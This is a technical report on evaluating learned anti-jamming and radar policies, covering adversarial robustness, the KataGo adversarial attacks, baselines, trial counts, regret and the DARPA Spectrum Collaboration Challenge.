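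A defender can use such an attack against a learned jammer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making*, adjust a radar's pulses so that the jammer misreads the situation. The radar trains a substitute to imitate the jammer's recorded behaviour and uses it to find the most misleading changes, so it doesn't need access to the jammer's network. The method keeps every pulse within the radar's permitted settings. In the experiments, this disrupted the learned jammers and improved the radar's detection of targets.

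Likewise, keeping a learned defender's network secret offers limited protection if an opponent can watch the defender long enough to imitate it. But the imitation goes out of date when the defender's policy changes, and the behavior the opponent observed may not cover situations that matter later.

*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a defender to tolerate false readings. The simulated link has five channels and three jammers. One jammer attacks when it detects enough transmit power, and the other two sweep the band. The defender picks a channel every 3 milliseconds and sets its power and modulation every millisecond. It relies on estimates of each jammer's power, which can be wrong by up to 10 watts. The jammers transmit at about 200, 32 and 32 watts (own calculation).

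The study compares two ways of making the policy more robust. The first searches the permitted errors for the reading most likely to make the agent abandon its best action, and penalises the network during training if the agent does so. The second calculates a range for each action's estimated value that covers all permitted errors. Training then pushes the ranges apart until the lowest estimate for the best action is above the highest estimate for every other action, so that no permitted error can change the agent's choice.

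With perfect sensing, the first method lowers performance by 3.11% and the second by 2.38%. Zhao and colleagues then ran each policy 200 times at several error sizes and counted how often it chose the action that the ordinary policy chooses with perfect sensing. For the ordinary policy, agreement fell to 42.2% at errors of up to 20 watts. The second method kept agreement at about 83.3% for errors within the 10-watt limit it was trained for. The first method agreed only 66.7% of the time even with no errors, but its performance loss was small, so many of its different choices must have been nearly as good.

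The errors in these tests were random, but an attacker would choose them. Suppose a policy picks the quieter of two channels whose true jamming powers differ by 20 watts. Each reading can be wrong by up to 20 watts either way. Errors drawn uniformly from that range reverse the choice 12.5% of the time, but an attacker who controls both readings can reverse it every time (own calculation). The 42.2% therefore doesn't measure the worst case, even for errors of that size.

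The second method should make such a test unnecessary, because its ranges are meant to cover every permitted error. But the formula for the ranges in the paper's appendix is correct only if the network has no negative weights. For example, if a unit subtracts one input from another and both range from 0 to 1, its output can range from −1 to 1, but the printed formula gives 0 as both the lower and the upper limit (own calculation). The program may use the correct version, and the policy was stable in the random tests. A worst-case search would show whether the guarantee holds.

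A policy that resists false readings can still be predictable. A policy that always chose channel 1 would be immune to every false reading but would lose every slot to a jammer that learned this pattern. None of the three jammers in this study learns the defender's patterns, so testers would need to check for predictability separately.

### What happened when researchers attacked superhuman Go programs

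The most thorough evidence on attacking trained policies comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing itself and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained their attackers against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the attackers improved. The same approach could help train a jammer that would otherwise rarely succeed and so have little to learn from.

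The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version that plays without looking ahead, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a new attacker. This one exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It won 95.7% of games against the patched version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting well above human level. It still won 72% of games against the original version at 10 million positions per move.

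Both attackers lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by exploiting particular mistakes, so a ranking based on ordinary games would not have revealed the danger. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. In the deciding game, he had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. By contrast, human experts who have learned the ring attack can beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

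Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added example positions of the ring attack to its training. The team also alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Finally, it built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type was to blame. New attackers beat all three:

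| Defence | New attacker's wins | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Example positions (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
| Example positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first new attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second new attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help against the attacks they were trained on. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time. But the attacker that won 81% of games against the final version was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train that version. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, which human players can easily learn to defend against.

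The experiment also shows that a failed attack can be misleading. The attacker that won 81% of games against the ninth-round program at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, and further training barely helped. A tester with only that attacker might have concluded that deeper search solved the problem, but the other new attacker still won 42% at 65,536 positions. Some attackers from earlier rounds also did poorly against their own targets, but the final attacker beat those targets. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

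*Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI, says that finding new attacks on the defended KataGo did take more compute than attacking an undefended one. In the nine-round experiment, however, most of the compute went into finding attacks. Training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender to resist them.

A designer who can't fix a learned hopping policy can fall back on uniform random hopping wherever the simple channel game is a fair model. Go has no such fallback because nobody knows a perfect strategy for it. Policies that also control power, modulation or a radar's waveform usually have no known safe fallback either, so they are more like KataGo.

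For those policies, testers should repeat the attack after every fix, using attackers trained from scratch against the new version. Adding a successful jammer to the training opponents is sensible, but a good score against that jammer is then weak evidence of robustness. Tseng and colleagues kept separate attackers that were not used to train the defence, and jamming tests could do the same. The test report should state what each attacker could observe, how long it trained and whether its results were still improving when training stopped. If they were, the policy's true worst case is probably worse than any result found so far.

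## Baselines, number of trials and the pass mark

Whether a policy's worst known result is good enough depends on what else the operator could use. Random hopping needs no training, and several other simple rules take almost as little effort. A learned policy that can't outperform them isn't worth its added risk.

### What a learned policy has to beat

Uniform random hopping is the natural baseline when the radio can change channel, because testers can calculate its success rate in advance. It should use a well-chosen power and modulation. Some papers use a "random" baseline that also picks these at random, which makes it much too easy to beat.

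A sense-and-avoid baseline shows whether learning does better than reacting to the current spectrum alone. In Elliott and colleagues' tests of a single radar, sense-and-avoid earned more reward than every learned agent.

Testers find the best fixed setting by trying each constant combination of channel, power and modulation, then score it on new runs. A well-chosen constant setting can be hard to beat, as the constant power of 0.39 was against Sagduyu and colleagues' threshold jammer.

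The bandit algorithm Exp3 learns during the engagement and needs no training beforehand. It keeps a probability $x_n(a)$ for each action $a$ and updates it after round $n$:

$$x_{n+1}(a)\propto x_n(a)\,e^{-\eta\hat\ell_n(a)}$$

The estimated loss $\hat\ell_n(a)$ is the actual loss divided by $x_n(a)$ for the action the radio used, and 0 for all other actions. The division compensates for the radio trying unlikely actions less often. Suppose a radio uses each of four channels with probability 25%, and the jammer hits it on channel 2, causing a loss of 1. The estimated loss for channel 2 is 4, and with $\eta=0.1$ the probability of using that channel falls to about 18% (own calculation).

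Over a long run, Exp3's average loss approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight, whatever channels the jammer attacked. But this comparison assumes that the jammer would have made the same moves against the fixed action. In the earlier two-channel game, always using A would earn 1.5 per slot against the recorded moves of a follower chasing an alternating defender, but 0 against the live follower (own calculation). Testers therefore have to run each fixed action against the live jammer.

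*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* shows how much Exp3's strength as a baseline depends on the jammer. Its simulated radar picks one of three frequencies for each of four parts of a pulse. The table gives the approximate number of pulses each method needed before it consistently reached an SINR of 3 dB:

| Jammer | Exp3 | DQN | The paper's best method |
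|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with fixed odds | 9,000 | 40,000 | 8 |
| Follows a fixed rule based on the radar's last two pulses | Not reached | 200,000 | 1,200 |
| Picks at random between the two commonest frequencies in those pulses | Not reached | 1,200,000 | 2,200 |

Exp3 learned faster than the DQN against the jammer that ignored the radar, but it failed against the two that reacted. At the radar's rate of 1,000 pulses per second, the DQN took 20 minutes to learn to handle the last jammer, and the paper's method took about two seconds (own calculation). That method keeps a separate strategy for each recent history, which suits jammers that look back exactly two pulses. A jammer with a longer memory would be a harder test.

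Baselines also need the same information and the same careful tuning as the learned policy. Abdolkhani and colleagues compared their method with a standard one that sometimes takes a random action. They tried several rates of random action and used the best one, 10%, which is good practice. Zhao and colleagues attribute their greedy baseline's poor results partly to wrong sensor readings, but they trained the competing DQN on correct ones. The DQN's advantage may therefore be due more to better sensor readings than to learning.

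### What recent papers report

These five papers from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how they report their tests:

| Study | Baselines | Repeated runs | Confidence intervals | Frozen policy tested on a new jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhou | Five bandit methods, plus the calculated hit rate of random hopping | 20, matched across methods | 95% | No |
| *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* | Exp3, DQN | 1,000 | 95% | No |
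| Zhao and colleagues | Greedy choice, random choice | 200 tests per level of sensing error, no count of training runs | None, but box plots show the spread | No |
| Abolhassani and colleagues | Ideal strategy, a bandit method, a stay-or-switch rule | None reported | None | No |
| Abdolkhani and colleagues | DQN with 10% random actions, fixed rule, random choice | None reported | None | No |

The two papers with confidence intervals study methods that learn during the engagement, so there is no frozen policy to test. But both papers score each method only against the jammer it is learning from.

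None of the five papers reports how much data uniform random hopping would deliver with a well-chosen power, though this comparison doesn't apply to Abdolkhani and colleagues' device, which has only one channel. *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* did include pseudo-random hopping, but averaged only five trials.

A smooth training curve doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. Abdolkhani and colleagues plot a running average in which each new episode has a weight of 1%. This removes the jitter within a run, but it can't show whether a second training run would have ended in the same place.

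### Averages and worst cases

Suppose two policies each face four jammers, with these success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Jammer 1 | Jammer 2 | Jammer 3 | Jammer 4 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 98 | 97 | 60 | 88.5 | 60 |
| B | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 87.25 | 86 |

A has the better mean, which treats all four jammers as equally likely. But an opponent who can choose the jammer will use jammer 4 and hold A to 60%. If the jammers appeared at random, A would be the better choice as long as jammer 4 appeared in less than about 28% of engagements and the other three shared the rest equally (own calculation).

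The mean also depends on which jammers the tester includes. Adding two easy ones that A beats 99% of the time raises its mean to 92% without improving the policy. Adding jammers can't raise the worst-case result, but one unbeatable jammer, such as one that blocks every channel at full power, would bring it down to zero for every policy. The list should contain only jammers that an enemy could plausibly field, and the report should give the result for each.

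Chen and Zhou's results show that the choice of measure can matter even more than the choice between mean and worst case. Their radio hops over 12 channels for 10,000 slots while a jammer attacks one channel per slot. The four jammers are a random one, a sweeping one, one that learns recurring hops, and a "white-box" jammer, which did the most damage to every method. The means in this table are own calculation:

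| Method | Mean data rate (Mb/s) | Lowest data rate (Mb/s) | Highest hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 2.432 | 2.336 | 13.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.457 | 2.399 | 10.5 |
| AUFH-EXP3++ | 2.468 | 2.441 | 8.9 |
| Risk-aware EXP4 | 3.031 | 2.934 | 10.5 |
| LC-Tsallis-INF | 3.503 | 3.231 | 17.2 |
| Chen and Zhou, basic version | 3.490 | 3.229 | 16.1 |
| Chen and Zhou, hit-aware version | 3.488 | 3.230 | 13.5 |
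| Chen and Zhou, capped version | 3.491 | 3.105 | 10.8 |

LC-Tsallis-INF, an existing method, has the best mean data rate and is practically tied for the best worst-case rate, but the white-box jammer hits it more often than it hits any other method. An operator who cares only about delivered data has little reason to replace it, but one for whom each hit does harm beyond the lost data might accept the capped version, whose data rate in the worst case is about 4% lower than the hit-aware version's.

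Uniform random hopping would be hit in only 8.3% of slots, a lower rate than the worst case of any method in the table. Exp3, Thompson sampling and AUFH-EXP3++ all delivered about 2.48 Mb/s against the random jammer, which is probably close to what random hopping would deliver. If so, the better methods' lead comes mostly from the channel measurements they use. A simple sense-and-avoid rule could use those measurements too, but Chen and Zhou didn't include one.

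### How many trials are enough

Let a trial be one complete engagement that the policy either passes or fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

No failures in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

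Requiring a perfect record also rejects good policies. A policy that fails on average once in 200 engagements is well within a 1% limit, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 engagements without a failure. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. Allowing ten failures in 1,700 engagements supports the same 1% limit, and this policy would pass about 76% of the time (own calculation).

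The bound covers only the jammers in the sample. Trials against a sweeping jammer, however many, don't bound the failure rate against a follower jammer. Testing several jammers also raises the probability that at least one of the separate bounds is too low. If a policy has no failures in 300 trials against each of four jammers, the upper bound that holds for all four at once with 95% confidence is about 1.5% (own calculation).

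Slots within one engagement can't be counted as separate engagements, because hits tend to cluster. A jammer that works out the hopping pattern will hit slot after slot, while one that doesn't may hit hardly any. If a jammer works out the pattern in one engagement out of ten, a test of ten engagements with 1,000 slots each has a 35% chance of missing the problem. Treating the resulting 10,000 clean slots as independent would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, but the correct bound, from ten clean engagements, is 26% (own calculation).

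For a measure such as data rate, testers can avoid this mistake by averaging it over each engagement and calculating the confidence interval from those averages. Chen and Zhou do this with their 20 runs. They multiply the standard error by 1.96, which suits large samples. For 20 runs the multiplier should be about 2.09, which would make their intervals roughly 7% wider (own calculation). They also test every method under the same channel conditions and random draws. Testers can then compare two methods run by run, which removes much of the random variation that affects both.

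Training is also random, so testing one trained network many times doesn't show how often training produces a bad one. Zhao and colleagues appear to have run their 200 tests at each error level on a single trained network per method. Even five successes in five training runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% among future runs (own calculation).

The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. A researcher claiming that a method works needs many runs. A buyer who will field one frozen network needs many engagements with that network, and can ignore the networks from other runs. But if the team picked that network because it scored best out of 20, part of its score was luck, so the buyer should test it again on new engagements.

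### Switching parts off

Testers use ablations to find out which part of a system produced a good score, since the score alone doesn't show this. They switch off one component, leave everything else unchanged and measure how much the score changes.

In DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, teams' radio networks announced over a wired link which frequencies they planned to use and when, so that others could plan around them. This was one of the challenge's central ideas, but nobody could measure how much it helped. Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues explain in *SC2 CIL* that the testbed offered no way to disable the link and rerun the same contest without it.

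They ran a simpler experiment with and without the announcements. Between 8 and 40 pairs of radios shared 32 channels, and each pair picked a channel at random every second. With announcements on, a pair that saw $N$ other pairs on its channel transmitted with probability $1/(N+1)$ and otherwise waited. Across 500 runs, announcements raised total throughput by about 5% with 8 pairs and by more than 12% with 40.

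Those gains are probably percentage points of the maximum throughput. Basic probability gives a rise from 80% to 85% of the maximum with 8 pairs, and from 29% to 43% with 40 (own calculation). Announcements would then increase throughput by almost half with 40 pairs.

Turning on the announcements also introduced waiting, so the experiment changed two things at once. A useful control would have pairs wait at random without information. With 40 pairs, even the best fixed waiting rate would reach only about 30% of the maximum (own calculation), so the information must account for nearly all of the gain. But the experiment can't show how much announcements helped in the challenge, where radios could move to another channel instead of waiting.

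Zhao and colleagues' ablation shows that a mundane part of a design can produce a large gain. Their radio normally adjusts power and modulation three times as often as it changes channel. It achieved 93% more throughput than a version that made all three decisions at the slower pace.

Chen and Zhou's ablation shows why one test setting isn't enough. Against the white-box jammer, their specialised learner alone delivered 3.239 Mb/s and was hit in 13.3% of slots, while the hit-aware blend of two learners delivered 3.236 Mb/s and was hit in 13.4%. Blending helped only in the setting that Chen and Zhou chose to make the specialised learner fail.

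Abdolkhani and colleagues' agent explores with the upper-confidence-bound bonus, to which they add a term for past jamming. They compare this with taking random actions 10% of the time, but not with the ordinary bonus. Without that ablation, we can't tell whether the new term helped.

Switching off exploration might also change one of their main findings. The agent with 10% random actions transmitted in 5% of jammed slots, while the new method's agent transmitted in none. A completely random agent transmitted in about half of jammed slots, so if the first agent was still taking 10% of its actions at random, those actions alone would explain the 5% (own calculation). The two learned policies may be equally good at avoiding the jammer. The fixed rule, which never transmits when it detects jamming, also transmitted in no jammed slots.

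### The pass mark and official rules

Testers should write down the pass mark before the final test, because it's easy to choose one afterwards that makes the results look good. It has to include a definition of a failed engagement, a list of the jammers and the baselines. For example, a policy might have to fail in fewer than 5% of engagements against each jammer, with 95% confidence, and deliver more data than random hopping in the worst case. Meeting the first condition takes at least 59 engagements per jammer, and 59 is enough only if the policy fails in none of them (own calculation).

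Chen and Zhou set the cap on their system's hit probability in a similar way. They decided to keep at least 95% of the uncapped data rate and, within that limit, to make hits as rare as possible. In 20 calibration runs, a cap of 11% met the condition, while 10% kept only about 93%. They then measured the chosen version on 20 new runs, so the final score doesn't benefit from lucky calibration runs.

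Official rules leave most of these choices to the test plan. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) aims to make failures of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon functions rarer and less harmful. It calls for realistic testing and requires weapons to work as intended against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. But it doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate, or define how well the adversary must adapt. It covers an anti-jamming radio only if the radio is part of a weapon system.

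An update to the directive was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which also warns that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the panel's approval the same month, which is a step towards legislation but not in itself law. Testers should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 wording. The department's separate manual, 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

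The UK Ministry of Defence published its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. One of the principles it puts into practice requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI applications within well-defined uses throughout their life.

Terms such as "adaptive" and "robust" can be tested in very different ways. A jammer that adapts to the defender could be one that switches between two detection thresholds, or one that a separate team has trained for weeks against a frozen copy of the policy. A policy could pass against the first and fail completely against the second. The customer should specify the opponent in the contract, including the computing budget for training it, and have someone other than the policy's designers build it.

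## Deciding whether the policy may keep learning in the field

A test result applies only to the policy tested. If designers freeze that policy, the result stays valid, but the policy can become less effective as jammers change. If they let it keep learning, it can adapt to those changes, but it will soon differ from the policy that passed.

Freezing the policy and letting it keep learning can both fail badly. The frozen power-control policy can't recover if the real threshold jammer is slightly more sensitive than the simulated one. A copy that keeps learning could recover, but only by relying on feedback that a jammer can block or fake.

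### What regret compares

Theorists usually judge a policy that learns during operation by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with some alternative. A lot depends on which alternative they choose. Let $\ell_n(a)$ be the loss that action $a$ would have caused in round $n$, and $a_n$ the action the radio took. Static regret compares the radio with the best single action in hindsight:

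$$\sum_n \ell_n(a_n)-\min_a\sum_n \ell_n(a)$$

A stricter version compares it with the best reply in each round:

$$\sum_n\big[\ell_n(a_n)-\min_a \ell_n(a)\big]$$

In the earlier two-channel game, the defender that alternates channels against the follower always picks the clear one. Its regret against the best reply is therefore zero, and its static regret is negative because always using A would have done worse against the same jamming (own calculation).

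Like Exp3's guarantee, both formulas assume the jammer would have made the same moves if the policy had acted differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this assumption makes no sense if the opponent reacts to the policy's actions.

Suppose a radio can transmit loudly, which delivers 2 units in a clear slot, or quietly, which delivers 1. Whenever the jammer detects a loud transmission, it blocks the whole band in the next slot. Over 1,000 slots, a radio that always transmits loudly delivers 2 units in the first slot and nothing after that. Both kinds of regret are zero, because a quiet transmission in a blocked slot would have failed too. But a radio that always transmitted quietly would have delivered 1,000 units (own calculation).

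Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, in which the loss depends on everything the radio has done so far:

$$\sum_n \ell_n(a_1,\dots,a_n)-\min_a\sum_n \ell_n(a,\dots,a)$$

The second sum is the loss if the radio had used action $a$ from the beginning and the jammer had responded to that. The loud radio's policy regret is 998 units. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds that ordinary regret has no natural meaning against an adaptive opponent.

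No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every such opponent. A jammer that remembers only the radio's first action is enough to prove this. Suppose the jammer picks a channel in advance and blocks every channel forever if the radio's first transmission uses it. The radio can't know which channel to avoid. If it picks its first channel at random from 16, it has a 1 in 16 chance of losing the whole mission, however well it learns afterwards (own calculation).

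High policy regret is not always a sign of danger, though. Another of the paper's opponents copies Exp3's calculations and attacks each channel with the probability that Exp3 gives it. Exp3 ends up choosing uniformly, so with 16 channels the jammer hits 6.25% of slots, the same as at the game value. A radio that stayed on one channel would rarely be hit, because the jammer's copy of Exp3 would keep giving most of the probability to other channels. Exp3's policy regret is high here because it does not exploit this flaw in the jammer.

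A guarantee is possible if the jammer remembers only the last $m$ rounds. The radio repeats each action for $\tau$ rounds and learns from the average loss, most of which then reflects the jammer's response to that action alone. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ after $J$ rounds, the policy regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

For Exp3 with 16 channels and a jammer that remembers two slots, the best $\tau$ over a million slots is about 37. A million slots take 2.8 hours at 10 milliseconds each, and the bound on the shortfall is still 0.16 per slot after that time. Uniform random hopping loses only 0.0625 per slot without learning (own calculation).

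Repeating a channel 37 times would also let a follower jammer hit about 36 of the 37 slots. The radio's policy regret would still be low, because staying on any one channel for the whole mission would do even worse. A designer should therefore ask how the radio compares with policies it could really use, including random hopping, and not only with constant actions.

### How long learning takes

The radar simulations in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* give an idea of how long learning takes in practice. This table converts the pulse counts given earlier into the time needed to hold an SINR of 3 dB, and adds the paper's simpler method, which models only the jammer's actions (own calculation):

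| Jammer | DQN | Model of the jammer's actions | Model of the jammer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with fixed odds | 40 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| Follows a fixed rule based on the last two pulses | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Not reached | 1.2 seconds |
| Picks at random between the two commonest frequencies in those pulses | 20 minutes | Not reached | 2.2 seconds |

The method in the third column observes the jammer's move after each pulse and calculates what each of the radar's 81 possible frequency combinations would have earned against that move. It therefore updates all 81 estimates after every pulse, while Exp3 updates only one. The method in the last column also counts how the jammer has responded to each recent history and uses the counts to predict the jammer's next move.

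This speed depends on strong assumptions. The radar has to know the list of possible jammer actions, identify the jammer's action after every pulse and estimate the signal and jamming powers well. The jammer has to follow a fixed rule based on a known number of past pulses. The 8-pulse result probably depends on the radar knowing that the first jammer ignores history. If the radar had kept a separate strategy for each two-pulse history, nearly all the histories in its first eight pulses would have been new.

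The paper also proves a bound on regret against the best reply in each round:

$$2\sqrt{(\sigma^2+1)\,N\,|\mathcal H|\,\log|\mathcal A_R|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pulses, $|\mathcal H|$ the number of possible histories, $|\mathcal A_R|$ the number of radar actions and $\sigma^2$ a limit on the estimation error. With 81 actions on each side, there are 43 million possible two-pulse histories. The loss per pulse is at most 1, so the bound guarantees nothing until about 760 million pulses, or nearly nine days (own calculation). The simulated radar learned in seconds, presumably because it encountered only a small share of those histories. Like all regret bounds of this kind, this one also treats the jammer's responses as fixed. The method picks whatever works best in the current pulse, even if that provokes a worse response in the next.

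Its counts also include every pulse since the first. If the jammer follows one rule for a minute and then switches, the old responses can outnumber the new ones for up to another minute (own calculation). Giving old pulses less weight would help but would make the estimates noisier.

Modelling the opponent isn't always faster. *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* compared its method with DPIQN, a DQN variant that also learns features of the opponent's policy, and DPIQN did worst. Predicting the spectrum and choosing the channel with the least expected power converged faster, and combining such a prediction with a DQN worked best.

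Whether learning outperforms random hopping depends on how long the jammer keeps the same behaviour. Suppose a radio with 16 channels delivers 50% of slots while it is learning a jammer's behaviour and 99% afterwards, while random hopping delivers 93.75% throughout. Learning then delivers more slots overall only if the jammer's behaviour lasts at least 9.3 times as long as the radio takes to learn it. A radio that learned in 2.2 seconds would need the jammer to stay the same for about 21 seconds, and one that took 20 minutes would need about three hours (own calculation).

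### A contest whose rivals kept changing

DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which ran from 2017 to 2019, ran learned policies against opponents that other people were still improving. MIT Technology Review reported that more than 30 teams entered. Each team built a network of radios that had to share a band with rival networks in an emulator, and in some scenarios with jammers.

Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the final report of the third-placed team, Zylinium, explains the scoring. Five networks of ten radios played in each match. A network earned points for each stream of data that met its speed and delay requirements for several seconds in a row. But if any network was below a set threshold, all five received the score of the weakest. If $s_i$ is network $i$'s own score in a given second, its match score is

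$$m_i=\begin{cases}s_i & \text{if every network reaches its threshold}\\ \min_j s_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold is 50, the leading team scores 80 and the weakest scores 30. Every team receives a reward of 30. If the leading team gives up some spectrum, so that its score falls to 60 while the weakest team's rises to 50, the leading team's reward rises to 60. The best policy therefore changes abruptly around the threshold, from helping the weakest rival to competing with it.

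The teams also had no live scores. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, by Shea, who co-led the winning team, GatorWings, lists only the teams' own estimates as a source of scoring information during a match. A network above its threshold could report the threshold instead of its true score. A learning agent therefore couldn't reliably observe its own reward, which depended on four rivals' results that it could only estimate.

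*Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) describes the qualifying event of December 2018. Fifteen teams had submitted their final code several weeks earlier, without knowing that one scenario would include increasingly sophisticated jammers. The official testing consisted of about 400 matches over five days. To win a prize, a network and the four others sharing its band each had to beat the result it got with 5 MHz of its own. Six teams managed this within their five attempts.

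Ten teams reached the final in October 2019, and five knockout rounds reduced them to five. According to Embedded Intelligence Research, the last round switched to awarding points by a team's rank in each match, so jamming everyone else would at worst produce a draw. Zylinium blamed its third place mainly on realising too late how aggressive the other teams would be.

GatorWings won the $2 million first prize by a single point over a team from Vanderbilt. DARPA (2019) credited the winners' "foundational reinforcement learning", but Shea says the team switched from its learned algorithm to a hand-built expert system. Rivals had rapidly changed their strategies, and probably their radios, in the last few weeks, and the learned algorithm couldn't keep up. Shea is the better source on which algorithm the team used, although other parts of the radio may still have used learning.

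The radio in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access* had up to 40 channels with ten time slots each, far too many combinations to learn directly. Reinforcement learning therefore decided only how much of each rival's spectrum to use, and conventional optimisation made the remaining decisions. Bowyer, Greene and colleagues trained a separate agent for each known rival using SARSA, a relative of Q-learning.

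Each agent reduced the situation to five numbers, such as the rival's reported score and the bandwidth it was using. With 80,000 possible states and 20 actions, each agent still needed 1.6 million estimates per rival. At one decision per second, a 15-minute match would supply data for at most 900 of them (own calculation). A neural network estimated the rest, but with so little data the team could hardly retrain every agent each time a rival updated its code.

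The expert system followed rules. For example, if both rivals were below the threshold and well behind, it quickly gave up channels. If everyone was above the threshold and a rival reported a higher score, it took more channels.

Bowyer and colleagues compared the learned policy with the expert system in ten pairs of matches, each pair against the same two rivals. The results were about equal in five pairs, the expert system won four and the learned policy won one. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time in five pairs with a winner (own calculation). The networks' positions also varied between matches, and in the learned policy's one win it had an easier position than the expert system.

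In one of the even pairs, both rivals reported high scores but scored poorly. The expert system relied on these reports and aimed for more channels, while the learned policy chose fewer, but both performed terribly. In other matches the learned policy used too many channels. The paper suggests that aggressive channel use worked best on average across the layouts, and that the agent's five numbers didn't indicate when the networks were too close together for it.

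GatorWings trained its policy offline and kept it fixed during each match. The episode is therefore evidence that frozen policies become outdated when retraining is slow, but it doesn't show what would happen if a policy learned during a match. The expert system didn't learn either, but its rules responded to the scores of the rivals present, so it needed no data on their latest versions. The final doesn't show which approach was better, because the margin was one point and Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA Spectrum Challenge finale* (2019) includes a remark that the final had surprisingly few matches.

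A later experiment showed that learning can raise a network's score when the opponents stay the same. In *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment*, Shea and Wong trained a DQN to choose how many of 20 channels a network should use. Five networks with identical radios and agents averaged a score of 16,751, 48% more than when each took a fair share of four channels. They gained by letting networks that were far apart use the same channels.

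But the agents chose five channels most of the time, so always choosing five might have achieved much of the gain. Shea and Wong didn't test that rule, and they left rivals with different strategies or radios to future work.

### Forgetting earlier jammers

A policy that keeps learning can lose what it already knew. In tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old estimate. After 44 updates, the original estimate has less than 1% of the weight (own calculation). Forgetting is useful if the old jammer has gone for good, but harmful if it returns.

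Neural networks forget more unpredictably, because training on one state also changes the estimates for others. A DQN's store of past slots helps preserve what it learned from them only while they remain in the store. If the store holds the latest 10,000 slots of 10 milliseconds each, slots recorded against a new jammer replace all the older ones in 100 seconds (own calculation). A jammer could exploit this by alternating between two behaviours, keeping each one just long enough for the radio to forget the other.

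Continual learning is the study of how to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The simplest method is rehearsal, which permanently stores some examples from each earlier jammer and mixes them into later training. Mixing in old examples slows adaptation. If they make up half of every training batch, the radio learns from new examples at half the rate.

Separate policies avoid the problem because training one does not change the others. GatorWings used a separate agent for each rival and recognised rivals by the style of their messages. But a rival that changed its strategy and kept its message style would still be matched with the old agent. A jammer sends no such messages, so the radio would have to recognise it from its behaviour. That takes time, and a jammer can imitate another jammer's behaviour.

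A third approach limits how much of the network can change. Haigh recommends training a deep network before the mission, then freezing all but the last layer, or adding a small, fast model that can retrain from very few examples. She argues that deep networks can't learn from a single example in the field, and that a rare enemy mode may be lethal before a system has seen it several times. A last layer with 100 inputs and 16 outputs has only 1,616 parameters (own calculation), so a radio could save a copy of it for each jammer it meets. However, the last layer can't learn to use a pattern that the frozen layers discard.

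Another team in the challenge, Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues (2020), found some evidence that a little local data helps. In *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction*, they trained networks to predict whether a radio frame would arrive intact. In heavy noise, predictions were much more accurate if the training data included some frames from the same link. The study had no adversary, so it doesn't show whether such data would stay useful against a jammer that changes.

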